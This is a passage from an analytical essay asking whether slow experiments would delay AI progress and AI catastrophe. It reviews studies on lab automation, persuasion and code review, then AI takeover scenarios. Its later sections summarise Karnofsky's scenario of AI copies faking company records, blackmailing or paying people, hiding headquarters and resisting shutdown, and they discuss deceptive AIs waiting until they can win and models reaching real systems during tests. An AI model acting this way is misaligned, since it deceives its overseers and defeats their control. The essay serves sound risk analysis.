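People loaded the machines and also changed the experiment. When identical wells gave very different results in the first round, Ginkgo's staff reformulated several ingredients so that the robots could measure them more accurately. After the third round, they improved the bacterial extract and the DNA, and gave GPT-5 a computer, internet access and the paper that described the previous record. Performance jumped in the next round, but because so much had changed at once, nobody can tell how much of the jump was due to GPT-5. However, GPT-5 had suggested several of the ingredients behind the previous record before it saw the paper.

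OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that its result covers only one protein and one production system. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the best recipes on twelve other proteins, only six appeared in amounts visible on a standard test.

GPT-5 tested 30,000 recipes to save 40%, and it succeeded largely because it could try so many. That is very different from the few revealing experiments Yudkowsky expects of a superintelligence. But the biology accounted for little of the delay. Six incubations of 20 hours add up to five days, less than 3% of the six months. The rest of the time went on working through the plates in batches, preparing materials and fixing problems, which more robots and better planning could shorten. If each round took two days, all six would take twelve days, about 15 times faster than the real project.

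### Experiments with a faulty simulator

A fast laboratory helps only if whoever directs it can choose good experiments and interpret the results correctly. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) tested this at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory with a standard problem in materials science. An AI agent receives a plate of unknown material, data from one heating experiment on it, and a simulator of heat flow. The agent may design four more experiments. It must then estimate three properties of the plate, such as how easily heat flows through it, and give a range for each that the agent is 95% sure contains the true value.

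In the hardest tasks, the simulator omits a real physical effect, such as a glued joint inside the plate or heat escaping from the sides, and the agent has to detect the omission without being told. For most of the nine models, the ranges they gave contained the true value in 20% to 62% of cases, compared with 94% for GPT-6 Astra and 99% for Claude Fable 5.2. These two models did not reach those rates by giving wider ranges. Astra's typical error was about 0.2%, compared with about 17% for Claude Opus 5.5.

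One practice task shows how Astra did it. The material conducted heat better as it warmed up, but the simulator used a constant conductivity. Opus heated the sample hard in every experiment and estimated a conductivity of 1.2, with a range of 0.80 to 1.75. The true value at room temperature was 0.70. Astra added some gentle experiments, in which the temperature barely rose and the simulator's error had little effect, and its estimate was exactly right.

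Both models had the same budget of experiments. Heating the sample hard a hundred more times would not have corrected Opus's error, because every trial would have had the same bias. This is good evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares' claim that a better scientist needs fewer experiments. A straight line through Opus's two results, extended back to room temperature, gives 0.71, so it already had most of what it needed. When Weston and colleagues let it reason for much longer, its ranges contained the true value 97% of the time.

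However, the "real" plates were themselves simulations with more detailed physics, so the tests did not include equipment failures such as a broken heater or a loose thermometer. The hidden flaws were also well-known ones that an expert would look for. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, takes the results as a sign that the most powerful models are becoming properly sceptical scientists (Clark, in *Import AI 482*). That seems fair for heat flow, where physicists know what a simulator is likely to leave out. Researchers often do not know this for a living cell, and it is harder to find a test equivalent to heating the sample gently.

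### Waiting for cells and patients

Clark also describes Petrichor, a start-up that is building a biology laboratory for AI models to use directly, much as they now use web search. The company promises to return data "as quickly as the biology allows". Common laboratory bacteria can divide every 20 minutes, but human cells in a dish usually take about a day, and a laboratory mouse lives for two or three years. Researchers testing whether a drug slows ageing have to wait for the mice to die, though they can save time by starting with old ones, as a team did in 2009 when it showed that the drug rapamycin extends the lives of mice.

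Trials in people take even longer, though money can shorten some of them. If 1% of untreated patients have a heart attack each year and a trial needs to observe 100 heart attacks, it takes ten years with 1,000 patients but one year with 10,000. More patients do not help if the effect is slow to appear, because a one-year trial of any size cannot show what a drug does in the tenth year of use.

Doctors sometimes avoid the wait by measuring an early sign of the outcome they care about. In the 1990s, researchers testing HIV drugs began to measure the amount of virus in the blood instead of waiting for patients to fall ill, and got useful answers within months. But an early sign can mislead. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart-attack survivors the drugs encainide and flecainide to suppress irregular heartbeats, which they regarded as a warning of sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but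 when a large trial counted deaths, patients on the drugs were more than twice as likely to die as those on a placebo.

An AI that understood the heart better might have chosen a more reliable sign. Someone would still have had to check that sign against actual deaths, but later trials could then have used it without the same wait.

### Trials, rules and the price of a drug

Clinical trials take about seven years and cost over a billion dollars per drug, according to Teslo, and she argues that speeding up the earlier stages of research will not change this. Her broadest evidence is Eroom's law, the observation that for decades the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell while scientists' tools became far more powerful. The name is "Moore" spelled backwards, after Moore's law about the steady improvement of computer chips. She also mentions "baby KJ", an infant whose doctors treated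 a rare disease with a gene-editing therapy made for him alone. The same scientists cannot easily treat the next child because manufacturing is so expensive, partly due to regulation.

Baby KJ is the more convincing example because the science had already worked, whereas Eroom's law has several possible causes besides regulation. A new drug has to improve on all the existing ones, and researchers may have found the easy drugs first. Teslo also notes that the decline seems to have eased in the past decade, partly because better knowledge of genetics has helped companies choose what to test. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI doubled the success rate to two in ten, each approved drug would need half as many trials, even if no trial ran faster.

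Institutions can also speed up. Teslo points to China, whose biotechnology companies had none of the big Western drug makers' licensing deals a decade ago and now have more than half. She treats the country as a natural experiment in the value of faster trials.

The pandemic provides an even clearer example. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, drawing on years of research into related viruses. The United States authorised the vaccine 11 months later. Trials and manufacturing were plainly the bottleneck, as Teslo would expect. But vaccines had typically taken about ten years to develop, and the previous record was about four. Companies and regulators went faster by overlapping the stages of testing, recruiting 30,000 volunteers for the main trial and building factories before anybody knew whether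 the vaccine worked. The virus was also so widespread that enough volunteers caught it within a few months to show whether the vaccine worked.

So one year is possible when governments badly want a product and its effects appear quickly. Amodei expects about the same time for a drug that works very well. That speed would be much harder to reach with a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, which develops over decades, and no government has yet shown the same urgency about ordinary illnesses.

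### Whether AI could talk its way past the rules

At a dinner, Teslo told an employee of an AI company that housing keeps getting more expensive although builders have known for decades how to make better homes. She thinks the obstacle is political will. He replied that AI would soon be "hyperpersuasive" and that it already beat professional debaters. If he is right, a sufficiently persuasive AI could create that political will.

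He is right about the debaters. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to prepare. The debaters and several AI models then tried to change strangers' minds about British policies in written conversations. Debaters moved people by an average of 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved them by about 13. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI by about 21.

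The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from speed. It wrote nearly 300 words in under a second, while a debater took a minute and a half to write about 50. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. When they questioned people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could detect no remaining effect on donations.

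These people had agreed to talk about politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied what happens when an AI has to find its own opportunities to persuade people. They gave a general-purpose chatbot they had built to 3,160 American voters. With some of them, it argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. After eight weeks, support for a payment of $1,500 a month had moved by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

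The main problem was that users seldom discussed the economy. Even after Velez and colleagues added features to encourage such conversations, four in ten people assigned to the persuasive chatbot never encountered the argument. People who encountered it more often were no more persuaded. Users also noticed the attempt to influence them and became slightly less willing to keep using the chatbot.

Neither experiment tested regulators, whose position is different. They have to read what applicants send them, so getting their attention would not be hard for an AI. But they also have data to check, colleagues to convince and laws to follow. Opponents of a change could use an equally persuasive AI, as homeowners who dislike a new development surely would. The most worrying case is probably an official who consults the same trusted AI every day. Neither experiment resembles that case, since one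 tested a single conversation with a stranger and the other an occasional remark about basic income.

Even a perfectly persuasive AI could not make up for missing evidence. It might persuade a regulator to approve a drug without a trial, but nobody would then know whether the drug was safe. Persuasion is more useful for removing rules that produce no information, such as planning restrictions or duplicate paperwork, than for replacing experiments.

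### More code than finished software

Programming doesn't involve patients, and AI already does much of the work, so it is a good place to see how much institutions alone slow things down. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, comparing those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Developers who used all three generations of tools, up to agents that work by themselves, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes). But they worked on only 50% more projects and released only 30% more finished versions.

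The gain shrank at each stage because people still had to review the code, combine it with other work and decide when to publish it. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. In the formula for combining thinking with experimental compute, this corresponds to a ρ of −3. If the two inputs have equal weight, even an unlimited supply of code would raise output by only 26%. Demirer and colleagues also found that the number of new apps had risen in four large app marketplaces, but people's total use of new apps had not.

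These figures describe a period when people still controlled the later stages, and companies can change that. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer asked them in June 2025 to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests (proposed changes that a colleague normally checks). Output rose by only about 12% when a developer first used AI, but it kept rising with practice, and the company had nearly reached its target after ten months.

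Reviewers each had about twice as many changes to check and could not keep up. Within months of the request, automated review covered more changes than human review did. Human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which suggests that the company lost little by checking less. But He and colleagues could count only the mistakes somebody had noticed.

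Automated review may not fully solve the problem either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of how developers check code, found no evidence that AI reviewers remove the overload that AI-written code creates. The evidence is only a correlation, and the most overloaded teams may be the most likely to turn to AI for help.

Institutions are easier to speed up when their mistakes are easier to reverse. A software company can relax its checks because it can usually correct a bad release the next day, whereas a hospital cannot withdraw a drug that a patient has already swallowed. Medicine will therefore probably stay slower than programming, even if AI becomes equally good at both.

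### The collective brain

A theory of human evolution supports Robbins' claim that innovation is social. The evolutionary biologist Joseph Henrich and the psychologist Michael Muthukrishna argue that people became inventive mainly by learning from each other. They describe a society as a "collective brain" in which ideas spread, combine and improve although no member understands the whole. *Animal and human innovation* summarises their view that social learning has driven IQ as well as inventiveness, and that inventions do not depend on unusually gifted individuals.

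One of Henrich's examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, which crossed Australia in 1860 and 1861. Stranded on the way back, the explorers ate nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people also ate, but they did not prepare it properly. It destroyed the vitamin B1 in their bodies, and they starved even though their stomachs were full. Of the stranded men, only John King survived; the Yandruwandha took him in. In *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, Patel generalizes that European explorers regularly starved where foragers had thrived for thousands of years.

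*Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* summarises a 2007 study by Esther Herrmann and colleagues, in which children aged two and a half did about as well as chimpanzees on problems about the physical world but far better on social tasks, which included learning from a demonstration. This suggests that humanity's power over chimpanzees comes less from a better brain than from an ability to accumulate other people's knowledge. That weakens an argument people often make, that superintelligence is dangerous because it would be to us as we are to chimpanzees.

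The study is weaker evidence than it first appears. It compared toddlers, who still had most of their mental development ahead of them, with chimpanzees whose average age was ten. *A cross-cultural investigation of young children's spontaneous invention of tool use behaviours* notes that in some other studies children did better than chimpanzees on physical tasks too. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the same tests to macaques and baboons and were surprised that the results were largely comparable to those of apes. If the tests barely distinguish macaques from chimpanzees, they may also miss real differences between chimpanzees and children.

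If the theory is right, it supports Robbins' argument that a single brilliant machine could not invent everything alone. Such a machine would be in the explorers' position whenever it needed practical knowledge that nobody had written down. But AI models learn from what people have written, and a company can run many copies that exchange messages, so the copies might form a collective brain of their own.

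*Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* names three things that make a collective brain more inventive: how many people are in contact, how accurately they pass on what they know, and how much they differ. AI copies would do extremely well on the first two, because millions of them could be in constant contact and each new copy has everything the original learned. They would do worst on diversity, because they start with the same knowledge and tend to make the same mistakes.

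A company could reduce this problem by training several different models or giving copies different experiences. Agents can also differ too much, like those that analysed one bacterial study in 18 incompatible ways. Such variety is useful only if they can find out which method is best. Current systems may also share very little information. *ScienceFlow* (2026), for example, describes a research agent that splits a problem between two identical workers, which share only their best score and a brief account of how they got it.

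Individual intelligence still matters under this theory. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* models how brain size, social learning and group size evolve together, and holds that accumulated culture can also make individuals better at learning alone. *Not by transmission alone* argues that researchers have focused too much on how ideas spread and too little on how people invent them. A collective of very capable minds could therefore have an advantage over humanity in both inventing and spreading ideas.

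An AI would still have to learn from trials, as human cultures did. Bitter cassava contains enough cyanide to poison people slowly, and South American farmers learned to make it safe by scraping, soaking and cooking it. This probably took generations, because the illness takes so long to appear that few people would connect it with the food. AI copies could share such a discovery within seconds, but if they had only sick people to learn from, they would have to wait for the illness too. A chemist today can measure the cyanide in an afternoon because earlier scientists identified the poison and invented a test for it.

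## Whether an AI catastrophe needs new technology

Past experiments have also produced weapons that still work. Nine countries together hold about 12,000 nuclear warheads. In a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly by famine, because smoke would block the sunlight that crops need. An AI that caused such a war would not have to invent anything.

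### The missing premise

Someone who fears AI can therefore accept Robbins' whole account of innovation and still deny that it makes anyone safe. The account is reassuring only if every way AI could cause a catastrophe depends on an invention that slow experiments would delay.

The premise that a catastrophe needs new technology is true of some forecasts, including the plague in *AI 2027*, but not of the disaster Robbins himself describes. Thorkell came with the kinds of ships and axes the English had faced for two centuries, and part of Æthelred's defence had already turned against him.

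### An army of remote workers

In his 2022 blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that AI could win a war against humanity without any such invention. He thinks the danger does not depend on the usual story, in which a superintelligence designs overpowering weapons. He assumes only that the AIs are as clever as people and that each can do whatever a person could do while working remotely from a computer.

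The argument has five steps:

1. Training such an AI takes far more computing power than running it.
2. Whoever trains the first one can therefore run an enormous number of copies straight away.
3. The copies earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each computer.
4. They obtain buildings and servers that people cannot easily switch off.
5. From there they gather enough equipment, or enough control over other people's equipment, to defeat everyone else.

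The number of copies comes from a report by Ajeya Cotra on how much computing power human-level AI might need. Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that one copy uses 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power that trained the AI could then run it for

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

which is about 300 million years, or 300 million copies for a year each. That is over 100 times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population.

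Today's models are much smaller than he assumed. Kaplan gives 10²⁶ operations as an upper limit for training most of the 2026 Claude models. If each copy needed as much computation to run as he assumed, that many operations would run about 32,000 copies for a year, comparable to the workforce of a large company but far smaller than the population of most nations. However, a current model may also need less computation to run. If it used 300 billion operations per word and wrote ten words a second, the same number of operations would run about a million copies for a year. Companies also own many more chips than one training run occupies. The number of copies could plausibly be anywhere from tens of thousands to many millions, and it would grow as companies bought more chips.

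Karnofsky describes in a long appendix how the AIs might stop people from switching off their servers. They could exploit security holes to fake a company's records, so that they seemed to be doing their jobs while they worked on something else. They could also deceive, blackmail or pay people to rent property for a headquarters that would look like an ordinary business. Once the headquarters had enough weapons and human allies, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. The AIs' final attack could involve new biological weapons, but mass-produced drones or hacked military equipment might be enough.

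### Whether the copies would act together

Karnofsky starts by supposing that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and will cooperate to do it. He leaves the reasons for later essays and says little about how the AIs would communicate, except that they could email each other.

Secrecy would be harder. If each of 300 million copies independently had a one-in-a-million chance of giving the plan away, about 300 would do so. A plot of this size could stay secret only if the copies behaved almost identically. They might, because they are copies, whereas human conspirators have different friends and consciences. But then a company that caught one copy would learn something about all of them and could withdraw the whole model at once, which no government can do to a rebel army.

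AIs from rival companies would be even harder to unite. Karnofsky considers the objection that they would balance each other, and answers that this would not help if AIs as a group had different goals from people and were willing to coordinate. That is true, but the objection is that they might not be willing. Two AIs can both have goals that people would dislike and still have no reason to help each other, and one might achieve more of its own goals by reporting the plot.

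### Power stations, robots and resistance

Karnofsky answers the objection that AIs have no bodies by asking the reader to imagine a huge population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet. People on Earth would be right to worry. But the people on the other planet would have their own farms and power stations, while the AIs would depend on ours. Like Cegłowski's stranded chip designers, the AIs would need human technicians until they had robots to replace them.

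The robots and drones in Karnofsky's scenario require no new science, but somebody has to build them in vast numbers. Factories take years to construct, and an AI would receive wrong parts from suppliers, just as Hotz does. So Robbins' argument has some force even against a takeover that uses only existing kinds of equipment.

Karnofsky expects people to do most of this slow work themselves because it is profitable. Over the years, they would give AIs more and more control over companies, vehicles and perhaps weapons, while the AIs mostly behaved well and waited. If he is right, the delay would come before anyone knew there was a conflict. Its length would depend on how quickly people adopted AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor's work on diffusion is a better guide to it than anything about experiments.

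He also thinks a world where people deliberately run very few AIs could be even more dangerous, because a single escaped AI could rent idle computers and multiply with little competition. However, people in such a world would presumably also monitor computers closely. Record-keeping like that in ControlAI's bill would make a large rental harder to hide.

People could resist by cutting the power to a few large data centres with very simple tools. They would hesitate if hospitals and banks relied on the same machines, and they would not all be on the same side. Robbins writes that when Thorkell landed in Kent, the local nobles paid him off and pointed him toward London.

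Karnofsky makes a good case that AI could defeat humanity without a revolutionary weapon. The case depends on a very united population of AIs and a great deal of machinery, and he does not try to show that either is likely.

### Losing influence without a fight

In their 2025 paper "Gradual Disempowerment", Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe an AI catastrophe that involves no plot. They argue that institutions serve people partly because institutions need them. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a company needs workers and customers. In Britain, income tax and national insurance supply about two-fifths of the government's revenue, so a government that lets its workers fall ill or emigrate loses money, whatever its officials think of them.

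If AI did nearly all the work, this need would disappear. A government funded by taxes on AI companies could neglect its citizens, as some oil-rich governments do. Citizens might still have the vote, but Kulveit and colleagues expect changes in the economy, politics and culture to reinforce each other. Those who controlled the new wealth could spend it on lobbying, and people who got most of their news and entertainment from AI might become more willing to let it make decisions. Each step could be sensible for whoever took it. For example, a firm that kept its human staff would lose business to one that replaced them with AI. In the end, people could permanently lose all influence over their future without any AI attacking them, which would be an existential catastrophe even if everybody survived.

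This scenario requires AI and robots that can replace most workers, and nobody has those yet. Slow experiments could therefore postpone it by decades, but they would not change its direction, because it doesn't depend on taking people by surprise.

The comparison with oil also suggests a solution. Norway was a stable democracy long before it found oil in 1969, and it remained one, putting much of the money into a public fund. If citizens secured a share of the income from AI while governments still needed their work, they might keep their influence too. Slower AI progress would give them more time to do this. But Norway did not have to compete with countries that had no citizens to pay for, and Kulveit and colleagues think competition is much of the problem.

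### "Slopworld 2035"

titotal, who doubts most stories of AI doom, wrote one in 2025 in which the AI is less intelligent than people. In "Slopworld 2035" a corporation called Vastum buys an architecture firm, sacks 99% of the architects and replaces them with a chatbot. A developer uses it to design a block of flats. The basement is in the wrong place for the pipes, there is no boiler room, and the tenants get black mould. The developer still makes more money than usual because the design was so cheap.

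Other industries do the same, until too few experts are left to correct the mistakes. A believer in AI then takes charge of reforming the American armed forces and connects an AI warning system to the nuclear launch system. The system has performed well in over a million hours of simulations, and a chatbot repeatedly assures the people in charge that nothing can go wrong. A few months later, the warning system mistakes a cluster of escaped balloons for missiles and starts a nuclear war.

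The people in this story commit the nerd's fallacy by thinking a machine that sounds clever can replace the people who inspect its work. They get rid of the feedback that Robbins considers essential, so his argument is a reason to take this scenario more seriously.

titotal considers it very unlikely all the same, because the public already distrusts technology companies and would demand regulation long before the end. But it needs much less capable AI than the usual forecasts, and it could happen even if the AI meant well. Better AI would not necessarily prevent it either, since the danger remains as long as people's trust grows faster than the AI's reliability. That point has aged well, although the chatbots in the story now look primitive. People are more likely to stop checking a system that is right 999 times in 1,000 than one that is right nine times in ten.

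Warning systems have failed in much the same way without AI. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles after mistaking sunlight on clouds for launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. The designers had not foreseen the error, and it did no harm because the report had to go through a person, who doubted it.

### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

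In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform hacking within months. On 22 September the journalist Alexander Martin reported in The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that software makers were fixing flaws at a record rate but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks (*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin, 2026). By 24 November, he reported, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in attacks since September (*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, Martin, 2026).

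The attackers were using programs that let an AI agent search a network for weaknesses and exploit them. Security teams originally developed this kind of software to test their own defences. One such program, Artex, was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission in October. The NCSC found that the agents worked faster than human hackers, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run, partly because capable open models are cheap. It also found that none of the weaknesses was new and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, had made the same point three weeks earlier. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes him as saying that the risk was growing "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers could now exploit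 long-tolerated flaws on a huge scale.

A lower price can make an existing attack profitable. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of stealing $50,000, so it brings in $500 on average. A criminal who pays a specialist $1,000 per attempt loses money and soon stops. If an AI agent can carry out the same attack for $50, with the same chance of success, the criminal makes an average of $450 per attempt and can try it on thousands of companies.

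The autumn's attacks are good evidence that known methods can do more harm when they become faster and cheaper. But human criminals and governments chose to launch them, so they are evidence about misuse by people rather than takeover by AI. Criminals also need a working economy to steal from. Incidents from the summer are closer to a loss of control. Martin writes that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as using exposed login details. Even so, a model that reaches systems outside a test is very different from one that plans to overthrow its makers.

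The NCSC's reassurance also applies only to the attacks it has seen. It warned that the agents were easy to detect because they made so much noise, and that later ones might be stealthier. A week later, the AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which reports tests on a simulated network with stronger defences than the institute's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke into it without human help in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The testers had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking. In April, the best result had been a model's success against a small, poorly defended network. The NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on the same day as the institute's report.

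Slow experiments offer little protection against hacking, since an attacker often learns within seconds whether an attempt has worked. Defenders are slower, often for institutional reasons. David Chismon, an NCSC official, cites security researcher Halvar Flake's saying that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. A company may need months of meetings to agree to fix a vulnerability that an AI can find in minutes.

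### What people could do with the time

Critics of the extinction forecasts can reply that slow progress gives people time to notice problems, test systems and pass laws. This has worked before, with the ozone layer. In 1974 two chemists warned that gases from spray cans and refrigerators could destroy it. British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments signed a treaty to cut production of the gases. If dangerous AI took as long to develop, governments could respond the same way.

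Time helps only if warnings appear and people act on them. Doctors warned about leaded petrol in the 1920s, but the last country to sell it for cars stopped only in 2021. In computer security, the warning came in June and the attacks increased from September. Three months is a short time to respond, but most of the necessary precautions were years old, and many organisations had still not taken them.

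Some dangers might give no clear warning. Karnofsky expects a few incidents in which AIs misbehave, but he thinks most of the AIs would wait until they could win, as rebels often do. In that case, even ten years of good behaviour would not distinguish a harmless AI from one that was waiting, if both behaved identically. More of the same evidence would not help, as with the video of the falling apple.

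Slow progress would help most with detecting deception. If abilities grew gradually, earlier models would probably try to deceive people and do it badly. Testers could also give each model chances to misbehave in settings that seemed unmonitored. People would be more likely to catch a deceptive model if more generations separated the clumsy deceivers from the skilled ones. They would then have to act, which might mean withdrawing a product that earned billions.

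Delay can also make matters worse. Karnofsky assumes that human-level AI arrives around 2036, and notes that a later date would increase his numbers because there would be more computing power to run copies of the AI. There would also be more robots for them to control, and more companies that could not work without them. In "Slopworld 2035", the extra years give companies time to dismiss the experts who might have noticed the danger.

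### Which scenarios depend on slow experiments

Robbins' argument therefore has very different effects on different forecasts:

| Scenario | What it still needs | Effect of slow experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond nanomachines, or the plague in *AI 2027* | A weapon that nobody has made | Possibly a long delay |
| Karnofsky's takeover by copies | Human-level AIs that cooperate, and many robots | Some delay, though adoption and construction matter more |
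| Gradual disempowerment | AI and robots that can replace most workers | A delay, but no change of direction |
| "Slopworld 2035" | Far too much trust in AI | Almost none |
| Criminals with AI hacking tools | Nothing | None |

The scenarios can also combine. In *AI 2027*, the AI gets its factories because people trust it. An AI that had gained control slowly, with existing technology and a lot of human help, could then spend as many years on experiments as it needed.
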